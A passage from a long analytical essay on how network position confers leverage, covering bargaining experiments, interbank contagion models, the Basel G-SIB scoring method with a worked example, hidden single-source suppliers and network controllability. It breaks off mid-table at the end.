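These results suggest a different outcome for the line of five if a good has to travel from one end to the other. Both Bs and C are then critical, because the trade fails without any one of them. In the experiments, two critical traders on a single path shared the money about equally, so C would probably earn about as much as each B. The network and betweenness scores are the same in both versions, but C is weak when neighbours compete for deals and strong when everyone needs C to complete one.

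Evidence from larger networks and real markets is mixed. Choi and colleagues cite one study of internet service providers in which betweenness was highly correlated with a standard measure of market power, and another of American municipal bonds in which central dealers charged much larger margins than peripheral ones. Neither result shows that centrality was the cause, because central firms may also be larger or better informed. By contrast, Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, in *Trading in Complex Networks*, found that a trader's location was not an important determinant of their price. Instead, traders raised their prices when they were on the cheapest path and lowered them when they were not.

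### Where central people do have influence

Centrality predicts power better in communication experiments, such as Leavitt's in 1951. Bonacich reports that the most central person typically became the leader, although later results, as mentioned above, were inconsistent. People can pass the same message to more than one person, so a well-connected contact is an asset.

*Network Centrality and Informal Institutions* (Breza, Chandrasekhar and Larreguy, 2015) uses a field experiment in India to show how this kind of centrality can affect behaviour. Villagers played trust games in 40 villages in Karnataka whose social networks researchers had already mapped. In a trust game, a sender decides how much money to give a receiver, who can return some of it or keep it all. Some pairs played alone, some in front of a third villager who only watched, and some in front of one who could also fine the receiver.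 Nobody was anonymous, so a receiver who behaved badly might suffer for it after the game.

When the third person could impose fines, senders handed over more if that person was more central. Transfers were higher with a third person at the 75th percentile of centrality than with one at the 25th, by 21% of the average transfer. Breza and colleagues attribute about two fifths of this difference to information, since a central person can spread word of bad behaviour further, and three fifths to the power to fine. A central person may be able to use that power more freely because others are less likely to retaliate.

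The effect was strongest when the sender and receiver were socially distant. Members of the village elite and of higher castes did not have the same effect, so centrality was not just a stand-in for status. A third person at the edge of the network led to worse outcomes than having no third person. The estimate for information is less reliable, because it became very noisy when Breza and colleagues left out controls for characteristics such as wealth and caste.

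The village experiment measured influence over other people's behavior, and the central villagers did not earn more. The experiment is still relevant to leverage because a damaged reputation is a loss.

These results and the bargaining experiments differ in whether dealing with one person uses up the chance to deal with another. When it doesn't, as with messages, reputations and orders, and people pass on what they receive, links to well-connected people add to a person's influence, and higher scores on the usual centrality measures go with more influence. When it does, leverage comes from having partners who have no one else to deal with, and a central position can be a weak one. In either case, being on the only route between others gives a person leverage, as long as those others need to reach each other.

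A node that influences what people believe may still have little bargaining power. A purchasing department may shape what a company's managers believe about suppliers because it hears from every part of the company, yet have little bargaining power over a supplier with many other customers. The third premise is therefore more plausible for an embedded AI that passes information between people than for one that bargains on an organisation's behalf, unless the other side has no alternative.

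### How the other side responds

People with little leverage can also gain some by forming coalitions. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Cook and Gillmore with three people, one of whom had a structural advantage. The two weaker people often formed a coalition when they could, and the coalition and the strong person then divided the profits almost equally. Coalitions were more likely when the imbalance was greater.

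People can also build new links. In *Brokerage rents and intermediation networks*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2023) let groups of 10, 50 and 100 people create their own trading networks under two payment rules. When only critical traders earned fees, people formed interlocking rings, so trades usually had another route, and differences in earnings stayed modest as the groups grew. When everyone on the shortest paths earned fees, a few hubs provided most of the links, and inequality grew sharply with group size.

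Because people were paid for being unavoidable, they had a reason to create routes around one another. Doing this takes time and requires people to notice that they depend on someone. It is also harder where a new link is expensive, as with a cable or a specialised supplier. Bargaining power is likely to last longest where replacements are slow to build, or where nobody realises that several routes pass through the same node.

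## Scoring banks by how interconnected they are

In banking, governments try to identify in advance the nodes that others can't do without. Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, names the banks whose failure would most harm the world economy. These banks must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's. The list can be used to test whether a score based partly on a bank's connections predicts how much its failure would harm others.

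### How one bank's failure reaches another

When a bank fails, its lenders take a loss, and any lender whose loss is larger than its capital fails too. This differs from a power grid, where a failing line shifts its load onto other lines.

In *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) simulated 1,000 banks linked at random. Each bank had lent 20% of its assets to other banks, in equal amounts to each borrower, and had capital worth 4% of its assets. If defaulting borrowers repay nothing, a bank fails once a fifth of its borrowers have defaulted. A bank with five borrowers therefore fails after one default, and a bank with ten fails after two.

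Contagion requires an average of at least one borrower per bank, because with fewer there are too few loans for a failure to spread. It also dies out once the average rises much above eight, because few banks are then vulnerable to a single default. Near the upper end of this range, fewer than one initial failure in a hundred spread, but when one did, it brought down nearly every bank. Spreading loans among many borrowers protects a bank from the first default but exposes it to many others once failures are common. Gai and Kapadia call the system robust yet fragile, although their network has no large hubs.

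Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved that the safest arrangement of links between banks depends on the size of the shock. For example, suppose each of ten banks owes 27 to others in the group and has capital of 2, and one of them can't pay some or all of its debt.

| How the ten banks are linked | Other banks that fail if 9 goes unpaid | Other banks that fail if all 27 goes unpaid |
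|---|---|---|
| In a ring, each owing everything to the next | 4 | 9 |
| Each owing the same amount to all nine others | 0 | 9 |
| Two separate groups of five, evenly linked inside | 4 | 4 |

In the ring, the first lender loses 9, covers 2 from its capital and leaves 7 of its own debt unpaid. The next leaves 5 unpaid, and the fifth lender is the first to survive. When all the banks are linked evenly, each of the nine lenders loses 1 from the smaller shock. But the larger shock costs each of them 3, more than its capital of 2. Dense links therefore absorb small shocks but spread large ones, and only separating the banks contains the large ones.

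Acemoglu and colleagues also showed that standard centrality scores can pick out the wrong bank. In their model every bank lends and borrows the same total, so eigenvector centrality weighted by loan size gives all the banks the same score. Under a large shock, whether a bank fails depends on what they call its harmonic distance from the distressed bank. This is the average number of steps needed to reach the distressed bank when each step goes from a bank to one of its borrowers, chosen with a probability proportional to the size of the loan. Banks close enough to the distressed bank fail, and those further away may survive.

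Direct losses on loans may matter less than these models suggest. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, used each bank's size, its capital and the share of its debts held by other financial firms to calculate limits on contagion. They found that losses on loans alone rarely bring down other banks. Serious contagion usually also requires something like bankruptcy costs or a general loss of confidence.

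### DebtRank, step by step

A count of failures leaves out banks that lose half their capital and survive. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012) designed a measure called DebtRank to include them. Each bank has a distress level h between 0 (unharmed) and 1 (failed). The impact of bank i on bank j is

W_ij = min(1, amount j has lent to i / capital of j).

The calculation for bank i then runs:

1. Set h to 1 for bank i and to 0 for every other bank.
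2. Increase the distress of each lender j by W_ij × h_i, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Let each newly distressed bank pass on its own distress to its lenders in the same way, but only once.
4. Stop when no bank has distress left to pass on.
5. Multiply the distress of each other bank by its share of the system's economic value, and add up the results.

Suppose bank A fails. Banks B and C each have capital of 10. B has lent 4 to A and 2 to C, and C has lent 1 to A and 5 to B. In the first round, B's distress rises to 4/10 = 0.4 and C's to 1/10 = 0.1. In the second, B's distress rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 because of its loan to C, and C's rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 because of its loan to B. If B accounts for 30% of the system's value and C for 20%, A's DebtRank is 0.3 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.19, whereas a count of knock-on failures would be zero because neither B nor C fails.

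Letting each bank pass on distress only once prevents endless loops but leaves out some losses. In 2015, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues proposed a version in which banks keep passing on each new loss. In the example, this raises A's score to about 0.21.

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to data on the Federal Reserve's emergency lending between 2007 and 2010. They had no record of which institutions had lent to each other, so they used the institutions' holdings of each other's shares instead. The 22 institutions that received most of the money formed a tightly connected group, and all of them were systemically important at the peak of the crisis. If every institution ranks high, the ranking is of little use for deciding which to rescue.

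A bank's impact on its lenders depends on their capital, so the same loans have twice the impact when that capital halves. A bank's DebtRank can therefore change quickly during a crisis even if the loans between banks don't. The measure may overstate the damage, because a borrower that has lost 40% of its capital may still repay in full.

### The Basel Committee's score

Regulators use a simpler method developed by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. The Committee sets out the method in the *Global systemically important banks* chapter of its rules, where it describes the method as more robust than the models available. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail.

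The method has five categories, each worth 20% of the score:

- **Size:** the bank's total exposures.
- **Cross-border activity:** its claims and liabilities outside its home country.
- **Interconnectedness:** its claims on other financial institutions, its debts to them, and the securities it has issued.
- **Substitutability:** how hard it would be to replace, judged by the assets it holds in custody for clients, the payments it handles, the share and bond issues it underwrites, and its trading volume.
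- **Complexity:** its derivatives, its hard-to-value assets, and its trading and available-for-sale securities.

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000 to express the share in basis points. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 for size. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks, the banks on the previous year's list and any that national supervisors add.

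The interconnectedness indicators are closest to degree, with each link weighted by its value. They don't include the identities of a bank's counterparties, so a bank that lends to sound institutions scores the same as one that lends the same amount to institutions about to fail. Harmonic distance and DebtRank both require knowing who the counterparties are.

Substitutability is the category that most resembles what determined bargaining power in the exchange experiments, where people gained when others had no alternative. It is also the only category with a cap. In 2013 the Committee decided that the category affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended, and limited it to 500 points. According to *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, the cap has spared the world's largest bank a higher requirement for ten years in a row.

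Banks that score at least 130 go on the list, and supervisors can use their judgement to add others. The Basel Committee's data page for the method, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, lists the score ranges, or buckets, and the extra capital each requires. This capital is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more.

### Scoring an invented bank

The table scores an invented bank against the Committee's sample totals for the end of 2024.

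| Category | Indicator | Invented bank (€ billion) | Whole sample (€ billion) | Indicator score | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2,246 | 112,282 | 200 | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims | 265 | 26,525 | 100 | 100 |
| | Liabilities | 218 | 21,778 | 100 | |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial institutions | 339 | 11,305 | 300 | 200 |
| | Debts to financial institutions | 222 | 11,117 | 200 | |
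| | Securities outstanding | 202 | 20,204 | 100 | |
| Substitutability | Assets in custody | 41,016 | 227,864 | 1,800 | 1,000, capped at 500 |
| | Payments | 379,380 | 3,448,906 | 1,100 | |
| | Underwriting | 91 | 9,105 | 100 | |
| | Trading volume | 4,935 | 493,546 | 100 | |
| Complexity | Derivatives | 20,044 | 715,872 | 280 | 160 |
| | Hard-to-value assets | 7.6 | 756 | 100 | |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 44.5 | 4,445 | 100 | |

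Most category scores are simple averages, but the substitutability score gives custody and payments a weight of one third each, and underwriting and trading volume one sixth each. The overall score is the average of the five categories, (200 + 100 + 200 + 500 + 160)/5 = 232. This puts the bank near the bottom of bucket 2, which requires 1.5% of extra capital. Without the cap on substitutability, it would score 332 and need 2%.

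Interconnectedness has little effect on the result. If the bank doubled all three interconnectedness amounts, its score would rise only to about 270, and its capital requirement would not change.

### The 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026. The list contains the same 29 banks as the year before, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

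| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JP Morgan) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

Two banks changed buckets, with BNP Paribas moving up to bucket 3 and Japan's MUFG moving down to bucket 1. The complexity indicators affected the score changes most, and the FSB (2025) had also attributed the previous year's moves largely to complexity.

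The process is slow. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that its new requirement, based on data from the end of 2025, takes effect in January 2028. A bank's connections could change a great deal in those two years.

A bank's score also depends on choices unrelated to its links. Treating the EU as a single area halves BNP Paribas's cross-border figure (Mok 2026, *EU carve-out halves BNP Paribas’ cross-border G-Sib activity*). American regulators run their own calculation alongside Basel's, and six US banks face higher requirements under the domestic rules (Walker 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed changing some of the numbers in its formula.

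### Lowering the score at year end

Because the score has mostly relied on year-end figures, a bank can lower it by shrinking for a few days. If the invented bank cut its derivatives by 15% just before the end of December, its score would fall from 232 to 229, which is in bucket 1. With risk-weighted assets of €800 billion, the bank would need €4 billion less capital, and it could rebuild the derivatives in January.

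Regulators call this window dressing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Basel Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it examined to the practice. Derivatives were prominent among the positions banks adjusted. The Committee asked banks for their views on using averages over the year instead of year-end figures, and it preferred daily averages, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) adopted final rules against window dressing and opened a consultation on the scoring method itself.

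### Does the score predict losses?

Researchers have few failures of listed banks to learn from, so they mostly compare the score with other estimates. These estimates also disagree with one another. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues, 2013) compared several measures based on market prices for US financial firms and found that they picked out different firms as systemically important. The rankings largely matched simpler ones by market risk or total liabilities, so the measures may have added little to these simpler rankings.

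Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon (2019), in *Pitfalls in Systemic-Risk Scoring*, found that although the five categories have equal weights, those that vary more between banks have more effect on the ranking. For example, substitutability makes up 43% of the invented bank's score even after the cap.

Alter, Craig and Raupach (2015), in *Centrality-Based Capital Allocations*, provide better evidence for using network position. They used German credit records to simulate losses in the banking system and redistributed a fixed amount of capital among banks according to different scores. Rules based on eigenvector centrality worked best, reducing expected bankruptcy costs by about 15%. But the scores and the simulated losses came from the same loan records, so this was not an independent test.

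Credit Suisse was in the lowest bucket of the 2022 list. Clients withdrew more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of that year, and in March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS, its larger rival, to take it over in a single weekend, with public guarantees. The score doesn't estimate how likely a bank is to fail, so the failure doesn't contradict it. The rescue also means no one saw how much harm an unassisted failure would have done. Still, the authorities judged a bank in the lowest bucket too dangerous to let fail without intervening.

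The rescue also shows that a bank's importance to the financial system doesn't guarantee its owners good terms. The state acted because of the risk to everyone else, but UBS paid about 3 billion francs for Credit Suisse, less than half its market value the previous Friday. The authorities also wiped out 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds.

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, the American banks that failed that spring, are a harder case for the score. None of them appears in the Basel Committee's lists of banks that report the indicators. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and the US government then used an exception for systemic risk to protect all depositors there and at Signature. The fear spread mainly because depositors suspected other banks of having the same weaknesses: large losses on bonds and many uninsured deposits. A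 map of interbank links would have missed this connection, because banks can endanger one another without any loans between them.

An outsider who used the official ranking to find the dangerous banks in early 2023 would have overlooked all three, though the Committee's score concerns damage to the world economy, and national regulators have their own rules for smaller banks. A proposed change would mean that even fewer banks have to report their indicators. Banks outside the main sample must now report if their exposures exceed €200 billion. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising this threshold to €350 billion would exempt 24 of them.

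### Technology suppliers as nodes

Most of these models leave out the companies that run the banks' computers. If many banks use the same cloud provider, its failure could stop them all at once, even if they owe each other nothing.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and lets European regulators designate technology suppliers as critical to finance. The criteria include how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, and how easily they could replace it. Designated suppliers face inspections, recommendations and possible daily fines, but no capital requirement. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist developer of AI models, though banks can obtain such models through those cloud businesses.

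The UK has a similar regime under a 2023 law. The Treasury designates critical suppliers, and the financial regulators supervise them. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) reported in July that commentators expected the designated suppliers to include large AI and cloud providers.

Shelby argues that dependence on a few AI suppliers resembles the cloud problem that led to the UK regime. When many firms build their services on the same models, they share a weakness that no firm can see from its own records or fix alone. UK regulators found in 2024 that about three quarters of financial firms used AI, and that large general-purpose models accounted for roughly a sixth of AI uses.

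The rules are also better suited to outages than to errors. British firms must set a limit on how much disruption each important service can suffer, usually a length of time. But an AI model can keep running while its answers get worse, for example because the supplier has changed it. This is a version of what Doyle and colleagues called failing on. Shelby gives the example of a loan-scoring model that gradually becomes less accurate as the bank takes on a new kind of customer. It still scores every application on time, so the bank records no breach.

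## Hidden single-source suppliers in supply chains

Supervisors can require a bank to say which firms it lends to and borrows from, but a manufacturer often doesn't know who supplies its direct suppliers. The firms that sell to it directly are called its first tier, their suppliers are its second, and so on. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi et al., 2015) describes how Ford, which then used 35 billion parts a year in more than 50 plants, had up to ten tiers of suppliers. A firm several tiers away can be essential to a manufacturer that has never dealt with it.

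### Three suppliers and one source

Suppose a carmaker buys paint from three firms so that it can cope with the loss of any one of them. All three buy the same pigment from the only plant that makes it. In a drawing of this network, links run from the carmaker to the three paint makers and then meet at the pigment plant, forming a diamond. The carmaker's records list the three paint makers but not the pigment plant.

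If three paint makers each had an independent 2% chance of stopping in a given year, the chance that all three would stop in the same year would be 0.02³, or eight in a million. If all three depend on one pigment plant that has a 2% chance of stopping, the chance that they stop together is at least 2%, or at least 2,500 times as high.

The measures in earlier sections may not reveal this danger. The pigment plant has only three links, the same number as the carmaker. Removing it leaves the other four firms connected, so the largest component shrinks by just one node. The carmaker still has to stop production, because its three suppliers all need the pigment and can't get it elsewhere.

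*A Theory of the Nexus Supplier* (Yan, Choi and colleagues, 2015) calls such firms nexus suppliers. Purchasing managers usually look for strategic suppliers, which are mostly first-tier firms with a large effect on the buyer's profit and risk, and assess them one at a time. A nexus supplier can be in any tier and is critical because of its position in the network and its ties to other firms.

A nexus supplier can also be a useful source of information. *Business analytics* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes how the electronics company LG learned that a chipmaker serving several industries was increasing production. LG used this information to lock in low prices with its own suppliers.

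### Disruptions from 2011 to 2026

A real case closely resembles the paint example. The German company Merck made Xirallic, a pigment that gives car paint a glittering finish, at a single plant in Onahama, Japan. The earthquake of March 2011 and the nuclear accident that followed stopped production there. Ford and Chrysler bought paint, not pigment, but they still restricted orders for vehicles in some colours. The plant restarted in May, and Merck later added production in Germany.

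In March 2012, an explosion and fire at an Evonik plant in Marl, Germany, killed two workers and stopped production of cyclododecatriene (CDT), a raw material for nylon 12, which is a plastic used in fuel and brake lines. Very few companies made CDT. Carmakers and their suppliers held an emergency meeting near Detroit in April to speed up the approval of other plastics. The plant was out of operation for more than half a year, but carmakers avoided widespread shutdowns.

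The chipmaker Nexperia sells cheap, basic components, but a dispute over its ownership disrupted car production in several countries. The Dutch government took powers over the Chinese-owned company at the end of September 2025, and in early October China blocked exports from its Chinese plants, which packaged most of its chips. Honda cut production in North America. China began granting exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month. Other companies made similar chips, but carmakers must test and approve a replacement before they can use it.

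A supply problem also halted Ford's F-150 pickup line at Dearborn for nearly a week in September 2026. Reuters could not find out what the problem was, according to Claims Journal's *Ford F-150 Truck Production Down Nearly A Week at Michigan Plant* (2026), so it is unclear whether a hidden supplier was responsible. Ford was already trying to recover tens of thousands of vehicles lost after a fire at an aluminium supplier in late 2025. Ford knew that supplier well, but knowing about a dependence doesn't prevent a shortage if no one else can quickly make the same product.

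### Spending is a poor guide

Companies often give most attention to the suppliers they pay the most. Simchi-Levi's group tested this habit in a three-year project with Ford. Their model estimates how much profit Ford would lose if a given supplier stopped delivering, whatever the cause, and Ford made the best use of its inventory and alternatives. This avoids guessing the probability of rare events such as earthquakes.

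MIT CEE's *Hidden risk in supply chains* reports no correlation between Ford's spending with a supplier and the profit Ford would lose if that supplier stopped delivering. MIT News reported in 2013 that the suppliers whose loss would hurt Ford most provided relatively cheap components. A missing part worth a few dollars can stop the sale of a truck. Suppliers that receive more of Ford's spending can also be critical, but ranking suppliers by spending misses many of the important ones.

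### How far the 2011 shock travelled

The earthquake also let economists measure how disruption spreads between real firms. It struck one region for reasons unrelated to business, so if firms elsewhere that had partners in the region later had different sales from those that did not, the difference can be attributed to the earthquake. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, using Japanese records of which firms trade with each other.

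The disruption spread to the stricken firms' suppliers and customers, and to firms linked to them only indirectly. An earlier version of the study found losses at firms two and three steps downstream of businesses that had closed. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster and its aftermath reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points. The stricken region was too small a part of the economy to account for the national slowdown by itself.

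Firms with partners in the region tended to form new trading relationships. These relationships limit the damage, but most simulations of supply networks leave them out.

### An index for every firm in a country

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, estimated how much the failure of each firm in Hungary would harm the rest of the economy. They built a network of 91,595 firms from 2017 value-added tax records, which show who sold to whom and for how much. They kept a link only if the two firms had traded at least twice, with at least 90 days between the first and last transaction.

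The Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) of a firm is the share of the network's output that its failure would affect. The calculation works as follows:

1. Set the failed firm's output to zero.
2. Reduce the output of its customers. If an input is essential, output falls as far as the scarcest essential input requires. If inputs are non-essential, the losses add up in proportion to their share of the customer's spending.
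3. Reduce the output of its suppliers in proportion to the sales they have lost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every firm affected, until no firm's output changes by more than 1%.
5. Take the larger of each firm's losses from missing inputs and missing sales, weight it by the firm's share of total sales, and add up the results.

The tax records don't show whether a customer could switch to another supplier, so Diem and colleagues use market share instead. They multiply each loss in step 2 by

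σ = (the supplier's normal sales) / (sales its industry can still make),

up to a maximum of 1. A supplier with 5% of its market therefore passes on little of its loss, since competitors can cover most of it. A supplier with half the market or more counts as irreplaceable, because its competitors would have to at least double their output.

In the paint example, suppose the three paint makers are of equal size, supply the whole market and each sell the carmaker a third of its paint. If one fails, σ is (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and the carmaker loses 1/3 × 1/2, or a sixth, of its output. If the pigment plant fails, all three paint makers stop, so σ is 1 and the carmaker loses all its output.

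### Thirty-two firms and one cascade

Each of the 32 riskiest firms in Hungary had an ESRI of about 23%. Another 133 firms had an ESRI above 1%, and the median was 0.00017%. The top 32 are 0.035% of all firms, whereas attackers typically had to remove about a tenth of a network's nodes to break it into small pieces.

The 32 firms have nearly the same score because each would set off nearly the same cascade if it failed. About two thirds of them depend so heavily on one another that if any one fails, the rest stop. The others are mostly small firms that supply this group, directly or indirectly, with something essential. Since the losses overlap, two of the 32 failing together would do little more damage than one failing alone.

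A firm's size predicts its index well in most cases, but poorly for the most dangerous firms. A statistical model using a firm's total purchases and sales, industry, market share and number of trading partners explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the index, and its predictions were typically within about a factor of two. But the largest of the top 32 firms was about 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Degree is no better a guide than size, since the number of customers added almost nothing once the model accounted for size.

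The list also changes quickly. Twelve of the 32 firms at the top in 2016 had been replaced a year later. A small firm can join the group by winning a contract with one of its members and leave it when that customer finds a second supplier.

### What happens when firms can substitute

The 23% figure depends on which inputs the model treats as essential. Diem and colleagues had no survey of what each firm needs, so they set rules by industry and tried several versions. The market-share rule applies in every row of the table.

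| Inputs that a firm can't do without | Firms with an index above 1% | Firms above 10% | Top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 | no group, and only two firms above 5% |
| For producers of physical goods, only physical inputs (main version) | 165 | 50 | 32 firms at about 23% |
| For producers of physical goods, every input | 258 | 77 | 47 firms at about 23% |
| For all firms, every input | 611 | 176 | 66 firms at about 42% |

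No firms are extremely risky if customers can partly manage without any given input. That assumption is too optimistic for a factory, but the one in the last row is too pessimistic, since a hairdresser can work without a new computer.

A customer's ability to replace suppliers also has a large effect on its losses. In an example from the paper, a supplier with 10% of its market provides half of a customer's supply of one input. When the supplier's output falls by a fifth, the customer loses 10% of its own output if it can't switch at all, and 1% under the market-share rule.

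The rule can err in both directions. Two firms in the same industry may make products that can't replace each other, as was the case with a pigment maker and its competitors in 2011. The tax records also leave out foreign suppliers. *Firm-level supply chains to minimize unemployment and economic losses* (2023) notes that some Hungarian firms have almost 100% of the market in their product category and so count as virtually irreplaceable, but their customers might be able to import the same goods.

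The model also has no inventories, prices or new contracts, and the length of each step is undefined. Diem and colleagues recommend the index for ranking firms rather than for precisely estimating lost output. The earthquake supports their caution. It struck many firms at once and reduced Japan's growth by about half a percentage point, while the index puts the effect of losing one Hungarian firm at 23% of output. The earthquake may not have hit any firm of similar importance, and annual growth can hide a sharp but short loss. Still, no one has shown that the failure of a single firm can do that much harm to a national economy.

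### Pairs of firms that are dangerous together

Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, applied the index to 86,385 firms in Ecuador, using tax records from 2015. They found 64 firms whose individual failure would cut output by more than 80%. This is far above the Hungarian figure, but the two studies use different data and lists of essential inputs.

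They also found that two failures together usually do no more damage than the sum of each alone. In a random sample of two million pairs, only 0.14% did more than four times the sum of their separate damage, and most of those pairs did very little harm in total. A targeted search found much worse pairs. In the most extreme, the two firms' separate failures would reduce output by a total of 0.36%, but their joint failure would reduce it by 94%, or 257 times as much.

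The damage grows because one failed firm would have replaced the other. Suppose a small firm supplies something essential to one of the 64 most dangerous firms. If only the small firm fails, larger competitors can take over its customers. If its largest competitor fails at the same time, the remaining competitors don't have enough capacity to do so, and the cascade begins, even if the two failed firms don't trade with each other.

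Market share doesn't reliably identify the pairs of firms whose joint failure would do serious damage. In one smaller network, losing the firms with the largest and fifth-largest shares of an industry would cut output by 35%, but losing the two largest would cut it by only 6.7%. Fialkowski and colleagues found the dangerous combinations by analyzing the whole network, whereas random sampling found no pair that would seriously disrupt the national economy.

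They describe the results as an upper bound if cascades take months to unfold, because firms would have time to adjust. They argue that amplification should still occur in a more realistic model, as long as enough strain can overwhelm those adjustments. The exact factor of 257 is much less certain.

### Who can see the network

Few countries have a complete map of trade between firms, and those that do keep it confidential. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) instead reconstructed a national supply network from communication between firms. It found a top group of 65 high-risk firms, similar in shape to the Hungarian one.

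Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2025), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, generated a production network of the United States with about 6.5 million firms and 340 million links, using only published tables of trade between industries and the distribution of firm sizes. Their method reproduced the uneven distribution of customers that others had measured in Japan. In their simulations, most firm failures cost the economy little and a few cost it a great deal, and a firm's size, degree and industry were not good guides to how much its failure would cost.

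They found that maps with fewer firms, or with only the major links, overstated the risk from the most dangerous firms by a factor of ten or more. The Hungarian network leaves out small and occasional transactions, so its 23% estimate may also be too high for this reason.

A generated network can show how many dangerous firms to expect, but it can't identify them, because the algorithm assigns links partly by chance. The assumption that an outsider can find the important nodes is therefore weak for supply chains. In the earlier simulations, an attacker could often find hubs by following a link from one node to a neighbour, but a hidden source may have few links, and suppliers often keep their own sources secret. An AI system in a purchasing department would start with the same first-tier suppliers as the staff, but one with access to national tax records could see much more.

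### Removing a single source, or using it

Customers who discover a hidden dependence can often reduce it by finding a second supplier. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner, 2025) estimated how much this could help in six networks of about 1,000 firms each from Ecuador and Hungary. Its algorithm swapped suppliers within the same industry while keeping each firm's input quantities the same and its output nearly the same.

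Well-chosen swaps reduced the average index by 16% to 50%, while random swaps left it roughly unchanged. About 55% of supply links disappear within a year, so firms have many opportunities to choose different suppliers. But a firm that sees only its direct suppliers can't tell which new supplier would reduce the risk to everyone else.

A hidden single-source supplier can use its position to raise prices only if it knows its customers have no alternative. Once a stoppage or a threat reveals the dependence, its leverage lasts about as long as customers take to find and approve a substitute.

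That time depends on how much spare capacity the rest of the industry has. In November 2026, Nexperia's interim chief executive said the company was "totally oversubscribed", according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). Some competitors had moved production from basic chips to more profitable products for AI data centres, leaving carmakers with fewer alternatives.

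## How many nodes it takes to steer a network

Steering a network requires keeping its nodes working and sending signals through them. The best dismantling methods break a typical network by removing about a tenth of its nodes, but the removed nodes can't direct the rest. Similarly, an irreplaceable supplier can stop its customers' production but can't decide what they do instead.

### From equations to driver nodes

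Liu and colleagues gave each node a number for its state, such as the amount of traffic passing through a router, and assumed that each state changes at a rate that depends linearly on the others:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the states of all N nodes, A contains the strength with which each node affects each other node, u lists the controller's signals, and B records which nodes receive them. Rudolf Kalman's rank condition tests whether the signals can bring the system to any state in finite time. They can if and only if the matrix

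[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

has rank N. B shows where the signals arrive directly, AB where they arrive after one link, and so on. Rank N means that together they can push the states in N independent directions.

Researchers seldom know the strength of every link. Structural controllability, which C.-T. Lin introduced in the 1970s, requires only that some choice of non-zero strengths passes Kalman's test, and if one choice passes, almost all do.

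Liu and colleagues proved that the minimum number of driver nodes is

N_D = max(N − M, 1),

where M is the size of the largest matching, meaning the largest set of links in which no two share a start or an end. If a link in the matching points to a node, that node can take its signal from the node before it. Each remaining node needs a signal of its own. The table applies the rule to three networks of five nodes.

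| Network | Links | Largest matching | Driver nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, 1→2→3→4→5 | 4 | 4 | 1 (the first node) |
| Star, from the centre to four outer nodes | 4 | 1 | 4 (the centre and any three outer nodes) |
| Ring, 1→2→3→4→5→1 | 5 | 5 | 1 (any node) |

The rank condition gives the same answers. In the chain, a signal sent to the first node reaches each of the others after a different number of links, so the rank is 5. In the star, a signal sent to the centre reaches all four outer nodes after one link and goes no further, so the rank is 2.

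*Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) measures a node's control centrality by the rank it achieves alone. In the chain, this rank is 5 for the first node, 3 for the middle node and 1 for the last. The middle node has the highest betweenness, and removing it splits the chain in two, but it can't influence the nodes before it.

### Driver nodes in real networks

Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum for 37 real networks. The share of nodes that had to be drivers ranged from 1.3% to 96.5%.

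| Network | Nodes | Share that must be drivers | Number of drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% | about 4,290 |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82.0% | about 5,950 |
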